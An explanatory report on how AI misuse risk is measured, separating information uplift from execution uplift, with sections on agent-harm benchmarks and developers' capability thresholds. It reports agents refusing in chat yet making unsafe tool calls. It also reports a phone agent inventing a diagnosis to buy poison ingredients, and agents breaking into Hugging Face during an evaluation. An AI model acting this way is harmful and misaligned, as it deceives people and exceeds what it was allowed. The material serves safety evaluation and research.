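# Information Uplift and Execution Uplift in AI Misuse Threat Models

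## What separates information uplift from execution uplift?

*Uplift* is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than without it. *Information uplift* comes from what the system tells the person, who then performs the step. *Execution uplift* comes from steps the system performs itself, through software tools. The difference matters because attackers usually lack more than knowledge. Carrying out an attack also takes practice, time and access, which a good explanation does not supply.

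Developers' reports suggest that AI now carries out more of the work in misuse than it used to. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, wrote that criminals were using AI to perform cyberattacks, "not just advise on how to carry them out". That November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group of spies who had done the same. Most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September 2026, involved direct execution or orchestration by AI. Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common execution is in ordinary misuse.

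### The basic terms

*Misuse* means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Analysts study it through *threat models*, which are explicit accounts of who attacks, by what steps, with what resources and to what effect. An amateur trying to extort money from a small firm and an intelligence service trying to read a ministry's mail belong in different threat models. The steps, in order, make up the *attack chain*. A common version for cyberattacks, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, starting with reconnaissance and ending with the intruder carrying out their goal. An AI system may help a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at the next, so it makes sense to assess uplift at each stage.

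It also makes sense to assess uplift separately for each actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Every actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, equipment or staff, and AI can add others. AI helps little when it supplies a rung the actor already has.

A language model on its own only produces text. A *tool call* is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software treats as an instruction, such as to run a command, fetch a page or send a message. The software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model as more text, which the model uses to produce its next step. An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools in this way, which acts over many steps towards a goal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, includes in its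 definition that an agent observes its surroundings and uses the outcome of one action to choose the next, "thereby causing side effects beyond the model itself". A *side effect* is a change outside the conversation, such as a sent message, an altered file or an order placed. Harm that an agent causes without a malicious user behind it is not misuse, and both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classify it separately.

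A model that gives advice and a model that acts both output text, but a person receives the text in the first case and a program receives it in the second.

### Putting a number on the gain

One simple measure of uplift compares success rates:

U = P(success | actor with AI) − P(success | actor with baseline)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The *baseline* is the set of tools and help that the actor would have without the AI system under assessment, usually at least a search engine, published documents and ordinary software. If 10 in 100 amateurs can finish a task with the baseline and 30 in 100 can finish it with the AI system, U is 20 percentage points. If the baseline also includes an older chatbot, U may shrink even though the new system is as capable as before, so the choice of baseline is itself disputed.

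RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, an experiment with human participants, reports that AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points on the easiest of its three attack chains, though the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, dividing performance with AI by performance without it. A rise from 10% to 30% gives a ratio of 3, and so does a rise from 1% to 3%, although subtraction gives 20 percentage points for the first and only 2 for the second. If performance without AI is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. Subtraction still gives a finite result in that case, but it makes a rise from zero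 to 1% look trivial, which it is not for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

If "success" means success at a single try, both measures show no uplift when AI lets an attacker try twice as often with the same chance of success each time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, account for this by estimating yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Their full model is statistical, but simple multiplication shows the idea. If ten attackers each try twice a year, succeed one time in ten and do $1 million of damage per success, expected damage is 10 × 2 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $2 million a year. If AI lets each of them try four times a year with the same success rate, U is zero but expected damage rises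 to $4 million. The extra $2 million is the *counterfactual risk*, which is expected harm with the AI system minus expected harm with the baseline.

None of these figures records who did the work.

### One repair, three ways

A harmless example is a small charity's website that has gone down after an update because a configuration file sends visitors to a folder that no longer exists. The charity's secretary, who has a password for the server but has never used it, asks an AI system for help.

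Suppose the AI only explains the fix. She describes the error, and the AI tells her what usually causes it, where the relevant settings are and how to correct them. She still has to log in, find the right file among several that look alike, edit it without breaking something else and restart the server. If she gets stuck on any of these steps, the site stays down, even if the explanation was accurate.

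Suppose instead that the AI coaches her. She pastes in what is on her screen, types the one command the AI gives her, and pastes in the result. When an edit fails because her account lacks a permission, the AI identifies the cause from the error message and suggests a fix. This is *troubleshooting*, which means finding out why a step failed and what to change before the next try. Two hours later the site is back. Her inexperience mattered much less because she only had to follow one instruction at a time. But she still made every change to the server herself, and if she had given up after an hour, the repair would have stopped.

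Alternatively, the AI can do the repair itself. The secretary gives an agent only the password and an instruction to get the website working again. The agent reads the server's logs, edits the file, restarts the server, and loads the page to check it. It then finds and fixes a second fault without her help.

The explanation and the coaching are information uplift, because the secretary performs every step. The agent's repair is execution uplift. The coached secretary and the agent might be equally likely to produce a working website, in which case U is the same for both. With either kind of help, she has to supply access to each website, but coaching also takes her an evening per website. An agent could repair forty websites in the same evening if she had the forty passwords.

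Experiments can partly separate information uplift from execution uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system, partly to catch cases where the person just passes on what the model produced. But a high score for the AI alone does not establish execution, because the task may only have been to write a document, such as a repair plan.

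### Other names for the same things

The vocabulary is not standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses the phrase "informational uplift" in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) while discussing when developers should add safeguards. The Forum is referring to specialised knowledge, troubleshooting guidance and procedural instruction, and it adds that such help may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and cannot get the materials.

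Help with execution has no equally settled name. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "execution gap" for the distance between planning an attack and carrying it out, which AI agents could begin to bridge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "skill-based uplift" for a gain in the ability to perform a laboratory procedure, as opposed to describing it. This differs from execution uplift because a person still does the bench work.

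Organizations don't even agree on what "uplift" means. According to the glossary and review in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance, the British government's AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between one model version and the next. The paper also argues that the word implies an improvement, when AI access can fail to help people or leave them worse off. In the formula, U is negative if bad advice sends people down the wrong path. Anthropic uses "uplift" for how much more harm an actor did with AI than they would have done without it, judged by speed, scale and depth, which is closer to counterfactual risk than to U. Two reports of "significant uplift" may therefore describe different quantities.

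A better-defined pair of terms comes from Google DeepMind. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, separate *capability uplift*, which lets people do something that was out of their reach, from *throughput uplift*, which lets them do what they already could faster, more cheaply or more often. This pair describes what changes for the attacker. Information and execution describe who does the work. The two pairs cross:

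| | Capability uplift (newly possible) | Throughput uplift (more, faster or cheaper) |
|---|---|---|
| **Information uplift** (the person performs the step) | An amateur learns from a chatbot how to complete a procedure that search results never made clear, and completes it | An experienced intruder asks for a digest of published software flaws instead of spending a day reading |
| **Execution uplift** (the AI performs the step) | Someone who cannot program directs an agent that breaks into a company's network | A gang that already sorts stolen data by hand has agents sort it for dozens of victims at once |

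Besides capability uplift and throughput uplift, Rodriguez and colleagues list "novel risks from autonomous systems", which include automated reconnaissance and autonomous cyber agents. This third item has no separate column in the table. Autonomy can provide either kind of uplift. An agent that runs an intrusion for a beginner gives capability uplift, and the same agent gives throughput uplift when a skilled group runs it fifty times.

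The columns also overlap. One person with unlimited time could in principle do a job that needs twenty skilled people, but in practice could not finish it. Anthropic's September 2026 cases include lone operators who sustained campaigns against many victims. The company believes such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The operator may have been able to do each task in such a campaign slowly by hand, but the time saved across all the tasks makes a new kind of attack practical.

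### Code, plans and borrowed hands

Working code is the hardest output to classify. A chatbot can provide a program as text, just as it can provide a recipe, but following a recipe takes some ability to cook, while someone can run a working program without understanding it. One case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 involved a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This counts as information uplift if the test is who performs the step, since people had to run the program, but it is close to execution uplift if the test is how much skill the person had to add.

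Writing a program and using it against somebody are separate tasks. The model did the first, but people still had to do the second and find buyers and victims. How much the model's work helped depends on what remained. Code that runs immediately leaves the user little to do, but code that needs a week of adjustment to the victim's systems still requires much of the skill it was meant to replace. When an agent writes the program, runs it and corrects the errors, the whole sequence is clearly execution.

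An agent asked to break into a network often drafts a plan before it acts. Until it carries out part of that plan through a tool call, its user has gained about as much as from the same plan written by a chatbot. An evaluator who credits the agent with an attack because of its plan has counted information uplift as execution uplift. If the agent completes four of ten steps and stops, those four steps are execution uplift, and the plan for the other six is information uplift.

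Some cases fall between the two kinds of uplift. Someone who copies each command from a chat window into a terminal without understanding any of them does about as much thinking as someone who clicks "approve" before each of an agent's commands, but under a literal reading of the definition, only the first person is performing the steps.

The distinction is therefore one of degree. The clear cases at either end are an explanation given to someone who must then do everything, and an agent that takes a goal and returns a result. For a system in between, CSIS's question of "how many hands it removes from the workflow" is more useful than which label to apply. An evaluator can answer it by going through the attack chain and noting who does each step and what skill it still takes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes a similar approach for biology, with separate measurements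 of information gathering, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A system could score highly on the first three and still leave a lone attacker unable to carry out the physical work.

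## Why is harm now defined by actions and not only by text?

Before language models could use tools, they produced only text, so safety researchers looked for harm in the text. The idea behind this goes back at least to 2011, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His examples included the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. By that standard, a chatbot is safe if it doesn't give out dangerous knowledge.

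The standard of whether a model tells people something new suits information uplift. It is little use for judging an agent that empties somebody's bank account, because the agent can do that without giving anyone new information.

### From answers to tool calls

Chatbot benchmarks, such as the well-known HarmBench, put the older view into practice. Researchers write a list of harmful requests and send each one to the model. A judge, often another language model, reads the reply and decides whether the model refused. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which evaluated text.

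ToolEmu (2023) was an early attempt to test what models do with tools. A language model simulated the result of each tool call, and a language model also graded the run for safety. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues point out in *AgentHarm* (2024) that the users in ToolEmu's scenarios meant no harm, so it tested for accidents and not for misuse. The ToolEmu judge agreed only moderately with human graders about whether a run was safe. Cartagena and Teixeira give its Cohen's kappa as 0.478, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

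AgentHarm tests misuse with 110 base tasks in which the user's request is openly malicious. The tasks cover 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about where to start, for a total of 440. A task requires two to eight of the benchmark's 104 tools.

The scoring is mostly a checklist. In one task, the user wants the agent to find a seller of fake passports and email an order. A program checks whether the agent called the three necessary tools, called them in the right order, and addressed the email correctly. A language model judges only whether the email asks for a passport in the right name, and it must answer "pass" or "fail". An agent that meets some of the criteria gets partial credit.

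Andriushchenko and colleagues first gave the models these requests without trying to bypass their safeguards. Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% and refused 1.1% of the requests. GPT-4o mini scored 62.5% and refused 22%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5% and refused 85.2%. These models are all more than two years old, so their scores are no guide to current models. The researchers' method of detecting refusals is less dated. They searched every message, not just the first, because some agents refused only after using several tools.

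### Checking what changed

AgentHarm's tools had no side effects. Its "send email" tool, for example, returned a success message without sending an email. The benchmark could therefore score only the actions an agent attempted, not their effects.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) checks the computer itself. In one of its tasks, the user wants to switch off a machine's firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, in order to get round security restrictions. Evaluators could score that request in three ways:

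- **By the answer.** A judge reads the model's reply. If the reply explains how to switch off the firewall, the model has failed the safety test, even if the explanation is wrong.
- **By the tool call.** A program searches the log for the relevant command. The model fails if it issued the command, even if the command had no effect because the account lacked permission.
- **By the changed state.** The evaluators start with the firewall on and let the agent work until it stops or runs out of steps. A program then asks the machine whether the firewall is on. If it's off, the agent has done the harm, whatever it wrote along the way.

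The benchmark uses the last method, as do several others, according to *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025). Tests of hacking ability on simulated networks rely on similar checks.

Fixed rules can also be more reliable than a language-model judge. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) compared both with human verdicts on 100 runs. Rules applied to the tool calls matched the human verdicts 98% of the time, and the judge matched them 80% of the time. The judge often missed attacks that had succeeded in a slightly different form, such as a message that asked for "payment information" when the target was credit card details.

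But a rule only catches what its author thought of. A program that checks for a stolen file under one name will miss the same file under another. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested a more flexible judge, a language model that used read-only tools to inspect the files, accounts and settings an agent left behind. They compared it with the same model reading only the record of the run. Of 127 harms, both judges caught 66, and the judge with tools caught another 33 that the other missed. In one of these, the agent had replaced a user's saved payment card with a different one, which looked like an ordinary edit in the record.

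### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of the time and found that they treated requests differently in chat than with tools, so testing a model's answers is not a good substitute for testing its actions. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it queried patient records and exported a document. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, 219 such cases remained among several thousand runs. Most of the harmful scenarios used manipulative prompts, so the count doesn't show how often this happens with plain requests.

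Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, give a cleaner measure. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and a tool version, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

With ordinary phrasing, divergence ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The lower figure offers limited reassurance, because Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The study is limited because all five models were open-weight and of modest size, and because the tool versions named particular tools while the chat versions didn't, so the wording changed along with the setting.

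### The phone study

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents that operate a phone as a person does, by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. They defined misuse entirely by outcome, counting a request as misuse if carrying it out would break one of six laws and regulations. They wrote 144 misuse tasks based on published violation cases. Harassment was the largest category, and others included fraud, fake reviews and purchases of regulated goods. The legal definition makes the labels clear but ties them to local law. The apps are Chinese, and the misuse categories include promoting the view that people shouldn't marry, which many countries would treat as ordinary speech.

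To test whether the models could recognise misuse, the researchers showed them the 144 misuse tasks, with 144 benign phone tasks as controls. They kept the agent's standing instructions and the screenshot the same and changed only the user's message, to ask whether the task was harmful and why. In a separate test, they told the models to carry out the 144 misuse tasks on a series of recorded phone screens and counted a refusal at any step.

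| Model | Misuse tasks judged harmful | Benign tasks judged harmless | Misuse tasks refused when told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 91.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 84.7% | 8.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 100% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 100% | 0% |

GUI-Owl, a small model specialised for operating screens, recognised 68.8% of the misuse tasks as harmful but refused none of them when told to act. It doesn't seem to have been guessing, since it labelled none of the control tasks harmful, and human graders gave its explanations an average of 3.8 out of 5 on the tasks it had judged correctly. Five of the six models refused fewer than one task in ten. GPT-5.4 refused far more but still went ahead with most of the tasks, even though it could recognise almost all of them as harmful.

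An agent that doesn't refuse a task may still fail to complete it. On the recorded screens, GUI-Owl completed 48.6% of the tasks under a strict rule requiring every action to match the recorded route. On a physical phone, where any route counted, it completed 39 of 50 sampled tasks. It averaged 58 seconds per task across the study, compared with 78 seconds for a person doing the 50 by hand. GPT-5.4 completed 3 of the 50 and refused 38. The five agents tested on a phone had an average completion rate of 68.8%, which matches GUI-Owl's recognition rate only by coincidence. In these phone tests, a human reviewer approved each action and blocked the final harmful one, such as tapping "send", so a "completed" task usually stopped just short of doing harm.

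In separate case studies, the researchers let purchases go through. They told Claude Opus 4.8 to buy products that included an ingredient for a toxic substance. When the shop required a prescription, the agent invented a diagnosis without being told to lie, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order. The harm was in the lie and the purchase, and a test for dangerous knowledge in an answer would have missed both.

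### Why recognition doesn't lead to refusal

Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation inside two of the small models, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS. They identified neurons that were more active on harmful questions than on harmless ones. These neurons were much less active when a model had to carry out a misuse task than when it had to judge the same task. The researchers suggest that later training to operate screens may have weakened the models' safety training, or that safety training based on questions and answers may not carry over to tasks.

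Artificially raising the activity of the neurons increased GUI-Owl's refusal rate from zero to between 62% and 65%, and lowered its performance on ordinary phone tasks by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the neurons affect refusal in these models. It doesn't show which of the two causes is right, or whether the explanation holds for large commercial models.

Other experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found that a similar internal signal weakened in four of their five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and mostly by making the model stop calling tools at all. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers trained models on written refusals. The training also reduced harmful tool calls in some models, but two others stopped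 using the tool even for harmless requests.

In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), models rated the harmful tasks as harmful more than 99% of the time when asked beforehand, yet their refusal rates in realistic runs ranged from about 16% to 78%. The researchers attribute this gap to the effort of planning. When they told the agent which tool to use at each step, Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 70% of harmful tasks, up from 27%. Having less to plan may have left the model more capacity to judge the request, although the list of tools might also have made the task's purpose more obvious.

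Another, simpler possibility is that a model looks for harm only when asked. It might answer "is this harmful?" correctly every time and still never consider the question while working through a task. In that case, it's misleading to say that the model knew the task was harmful and did it anyway.

### When no single step is harmful

Reporting a competitor's posts hundreds of times is an attack, even though each tap looks the same as a proper report of an abusive post. Sun and colleagues included tasks of this kind, such as mass reporting and bulk liking, because the harm comes from repetition. Such tasks are awkward to test. On a physical phone, they counted a bulk task as complete after two actions, which is too few to amount to a campaign. In recorded cases, attackers have also divided their work into tasks that each look innocent.

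One solution is to label each step in the light of the whole task, as Ma and colleagues did for 375 harmful tasks. They then measured how far an agent got:

harm progression = harmful steps carried out ÷ harmful steps in the plan

If a five-step plan has three steps labelled harmful and the agent carries out two of them, it scores 2/3. The labels depend on each step's purpose because the agents had general-purpose tools such as web search, and the same search could be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Cartagena and Teixeira are stricter about look-ups. In most of their test domains, they count any call to a tool that holds sensitive data as a forbidden action, whatever the model does with the result.

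Counting a search as harm is reasonable for private records, since reading a stranger's medical file is a violation even if nothing else happens. It's harder to defend for a search of the public web, which changes almost nothing. There, the agent is being judged by the purpose of the search, and checking what changed can't reveal that purpose. Similarly, an administrator who switches off a firewall for maintenance leaves the machine in the same state as an intruder who switches it off, and the difference is in the text of the request.

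A low harm score can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues found that some agents appeared safer on longer tasks because they failed to complete them, and the scoring counted these failures as refusals.

### The case for keeping text

The strongest reason to keep text in the definition of harm is information uplift. If a chatbot teaches someone how to carry out an attack, no file or account changes during the conversation. Any harm comes later, when the person acts, and by then the evaluator has nothing left to inspect. If the definition covered only the AI's own actions, a chatbot that taught attackers well would get a perfect safety score.

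Text also reveals harms that the final state doesn't. In Setia and colleagues' comparison, the judge that read the record caught 10 harms that the other judge missed. In eight of them, the harm was that the agent had complied with an instruction it should have refused, though it left the computer unchanged. A judge can't detect a failed attempt from the final state alone.

AI companies also have a practical reason to define harm by actions. Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a company hosting a model sees only the model's inputs and outputs. It can read a tool call that sends an email, but it can't see whether the email arrived or how it affected the person who opened it.

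The argument for defining harm by actions is that text in these cases is either evidence of a harmful action or a means to one. An alarming answer that repeats a textbook, or gets it wrong, may add nothing to what an attacker can do, and a judge who reads only the answer may not notice. On this view, evaluators should assess dangerous advice by what people manage to do with it. This is a good reason not to treat every alarming answer as a harm, but a company has to decide whether to release an answer before anyone has acted on it, with only the text to go on.

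For agents, evaluators can use both kinds of evidence, the record and the state. Setia and colleagues counted a run as harmful if either the record judge or the state judge flagged it, which caught 86% of the harms. The record judge alone caught 60%, and the state judge alone caught 78%. Adding the state judge to the record judge also raised false alarms from 6 to 15 out of 86 in the one environment with a large set of harmless runs. The study was small, with one agent model in each of three environments. A single judge given both the record and the inspection tools did slightly worse than the two separate judges combined, and it made about half as many tool calls to check what had happened as it did without the record.

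## How do developers' safety thresholds treat the two?

AI companies have to decide how to protect a model before anyone uses it in an attack, so most large developers have published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on what a model might "help someone do" or "be able to do on its own", which is close to the distinction between information and execution uplift.

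OpenAI has two levels for each kind of risk it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The wording of a safety threshold affects which models count as dangerous and which tests a developer has to run. A developer whose threshold covers only advice could overlook an agent that carries out attacks but explains them badly.

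### The wording, clause by clause

Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025. Version 3.0 followed that September as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and the current version, 3.1, is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta (2025) issued version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025 and has since replaced it with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The wording below for Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft comes from lists in two publications by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. These are its biology brief of May 2025 and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from February 2026. The cyber list still had Meta's older wording as of January 2026, so Meta's version 2 probably came later.

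In the last column, "telling" means information uplift, "doing" means execution uplift, and "both" means the wording covers either. The labels are approximate, because a model can "assist" someone by doing part of the work.

| Developer and version | Level | What the model can do | Telling or doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biology, High | Give novices enough help to create a known threat | Telling |
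| | Biology, Critical (first condition) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Telling |
| | Biology, Critical (second condition) | Complete the full cycle of making a threat when connected to equipment | Doing |
| Amazon (May 2025) | Biology | Give expert-level "interactive instruction" that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Telling |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Biology, CBRN-3 | Significantly assist people with a basic science background | Telling |
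| Microsoft (May 2025) | Biology, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or greatly lower the barriers for a low-skilled actor | Telling |
| Meta, version 2 | Biology, first outcome | Contribute substantially to a small, low-skilled group succeeding at complex laboratory work | Telling |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Biology | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm | Both |
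| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks | Doing |
| | Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Doing |
| Amazon (January 2026) | Cyber | Help a moderately skilled person discover flaws and automate their exploitation | Both |
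| Anthropic (January 2026) | Cyber | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Both |
| Microsoft (January 2026) | Cyber, Low | Help gather public information | Telling |
| | Cyber, Critical | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or enable experts to carry out new attacks | Both |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of whole attacks on poorly protected organisations, for example through full automation | Doing |
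| | Cyber uplift 1 | Assist with high-impact attacks and cut their cost at least tenfold | Both |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Cyber uplift 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Both |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Cyber, first outcome | Automate the whole compromise of a well-protected company network | Doing |
| Meta, version 2 | Cyber, first outcome | Contribute substantially to compromising a network with typical protection | Both |

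Nearly all the biology clauses are written for cases where a person does the work, while most of the cyber clauses cover attacks that the model carries out. Several of the biology thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and some cover the full group of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### Biology: help for a person

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, enough extra help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The novice still does the laboratory work. A model reaches the Critical threshold by meeting either of two conditions, one of which is that it completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention" when connected to tools and equipment.

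OpenAI's High and Critical levels don't correspond to information uplift and execution uplift, because a model can also reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the expert still does the work. The biology thresholds mention execution only when the model carries out the whole process. No level specifically covers a model that runs half of the laboratory work for a novice, although it would presumably count as High if the novice could then finish the job.

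OpenAI gives examples of what it means in a parallel document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework has three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical wording. The middle tier's example is information as good as a conversation with a specialist, which lets the user troubleshoot successfully. The bottom tier already includes step-by-step guidance. The lower two tiers therefore differ in how good the advice is and who can use it, and the model doesn't act in either.

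Amazon's threshold uses the phrase "interactive instruction", which describes coaching. It also requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, which is a stricter condition than understanding how to do so. Anthropic's CBRN-3 level assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Its CBRN-4 level covered substantial help to state weapons programmes of moderate means.

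Anthropic has since adopted levels called CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so significant uplift alone was not enough to cross the threshold.

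In its May 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus among its members only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors. Several companies, but not all, also had thresholds for helping skilled scientists. The Forum listed autonomous biological research as one of several abilities that may indicate a model could help non-experts, not as a consensus threshold. This ability is a reasonable warning sign, but a model that can run experiments by itself may not be good at coaching a beginner through them.

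### Cyber: from advice to automation

Both of OpenAI's cyber levels concern execution. A model reaches High if it removes what currently limits the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can find *zero-day* flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker, and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

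OpenAI has no cyber level for a beginner who learns to hack from a chatbot. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, even "material technical assistance" to an attack in progress falls in the bottom tier if the attack uses known methods.

A model that can carry out attacks, rather than only advise on them, could also attack without a malicious user. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse for models at the High level in biology. For models at the High level in cyber, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

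Microsoft's four cyber tiers progress from information uplift towards execution uplift. At Low, a model helps collect public information but can't meaningfully plan or execute an attack. At Medium, it partly automates tasks such as choosing targets and planning, but Microsoft explicitly excludes execution. At High, it gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help to "create and conduct" highly destructive attacks. At Critical, it helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws or enables experts to carry out new attacks on well-protected targets. Even at Critical, Microsoft describes people attacking with the model's help rather than a model attacking alone.

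Google DeepMind used to separate the two kinds of uplift. The "autonomy" level in version 2.0 addressed throughput uplift. DeepMind reasoned that people with little expertise could already attack poorly protected organisations, and that automation would make such attacks much cheaper. The "uplift" level was about helping fairly well-resourced attackers strike targets such as government bodies and critical infrastructure.

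Google removed the autonomy level in version 3.0 and reworded the uplift level. It gave no reason, so it isn't clear whether it meant to merge the two levels or drop one. A fully automated attacker would still cross the remaining threshold if it added enough expected harm, but cheap attacks on small organisations now count only if their combined damage is severe. Google kept this wording in version 3.1 and recommended stronger protection against theft of the model. In that version it also added a lower biology level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm, but it added no equivalent for cyber.

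Meta's change went in a similar direction. In version 1.1, Meta's first cyber outcome required complete automation of an attack on a network with state-of-the-art protection. In version 2, the AI only has to contribute substantially to an attack on a network with protection typical of its kind, at significantly lower cost or in significantly less time than would be feasible without frontier AI. The new threshold is lower because people can do part of the work and the target can be less well protected. Meta still requires automation in its second cyber outcome, which covers the discovery and exploitation of zero-day flaws in popular software.

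The Frontier Model Forum concluded in February 2026 that cyber thresholds had converged on two types. One is "non-expert uplift", where the model significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the other is "autonomous cyberattack", where AI carries out the whole attack without human intervention.

The Forum's list suggests looser agreement. Amazon and Microsoft mention attackers of low or moderate skill but not attacks that run without people, while OpenAI and version 1.1 of Meta's framework mention such attacks but not attackers of low or moderate skill. Anthropic covers enhancing and automating attacks in one clause without saying whose skill matters, and Google specifies neither skill nor automation. The frameworks may contain more than the Forum listed, but the evidence is stronger that the two concerns are common across the industry than that every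 company shares two thresholds.

### The Astra designation

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks.

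This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws by itself. But the first Critical condition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate from a small number of targets. The announcement includes no comparable result for the second condition, which is planning and carrying out an entire new kind of attack from a general goal. OpenAI also did the assessment itself, and the benchmark results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the default.

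In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, it stopped only some of the work. It paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before the designation, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after adding new safety and security requirements.

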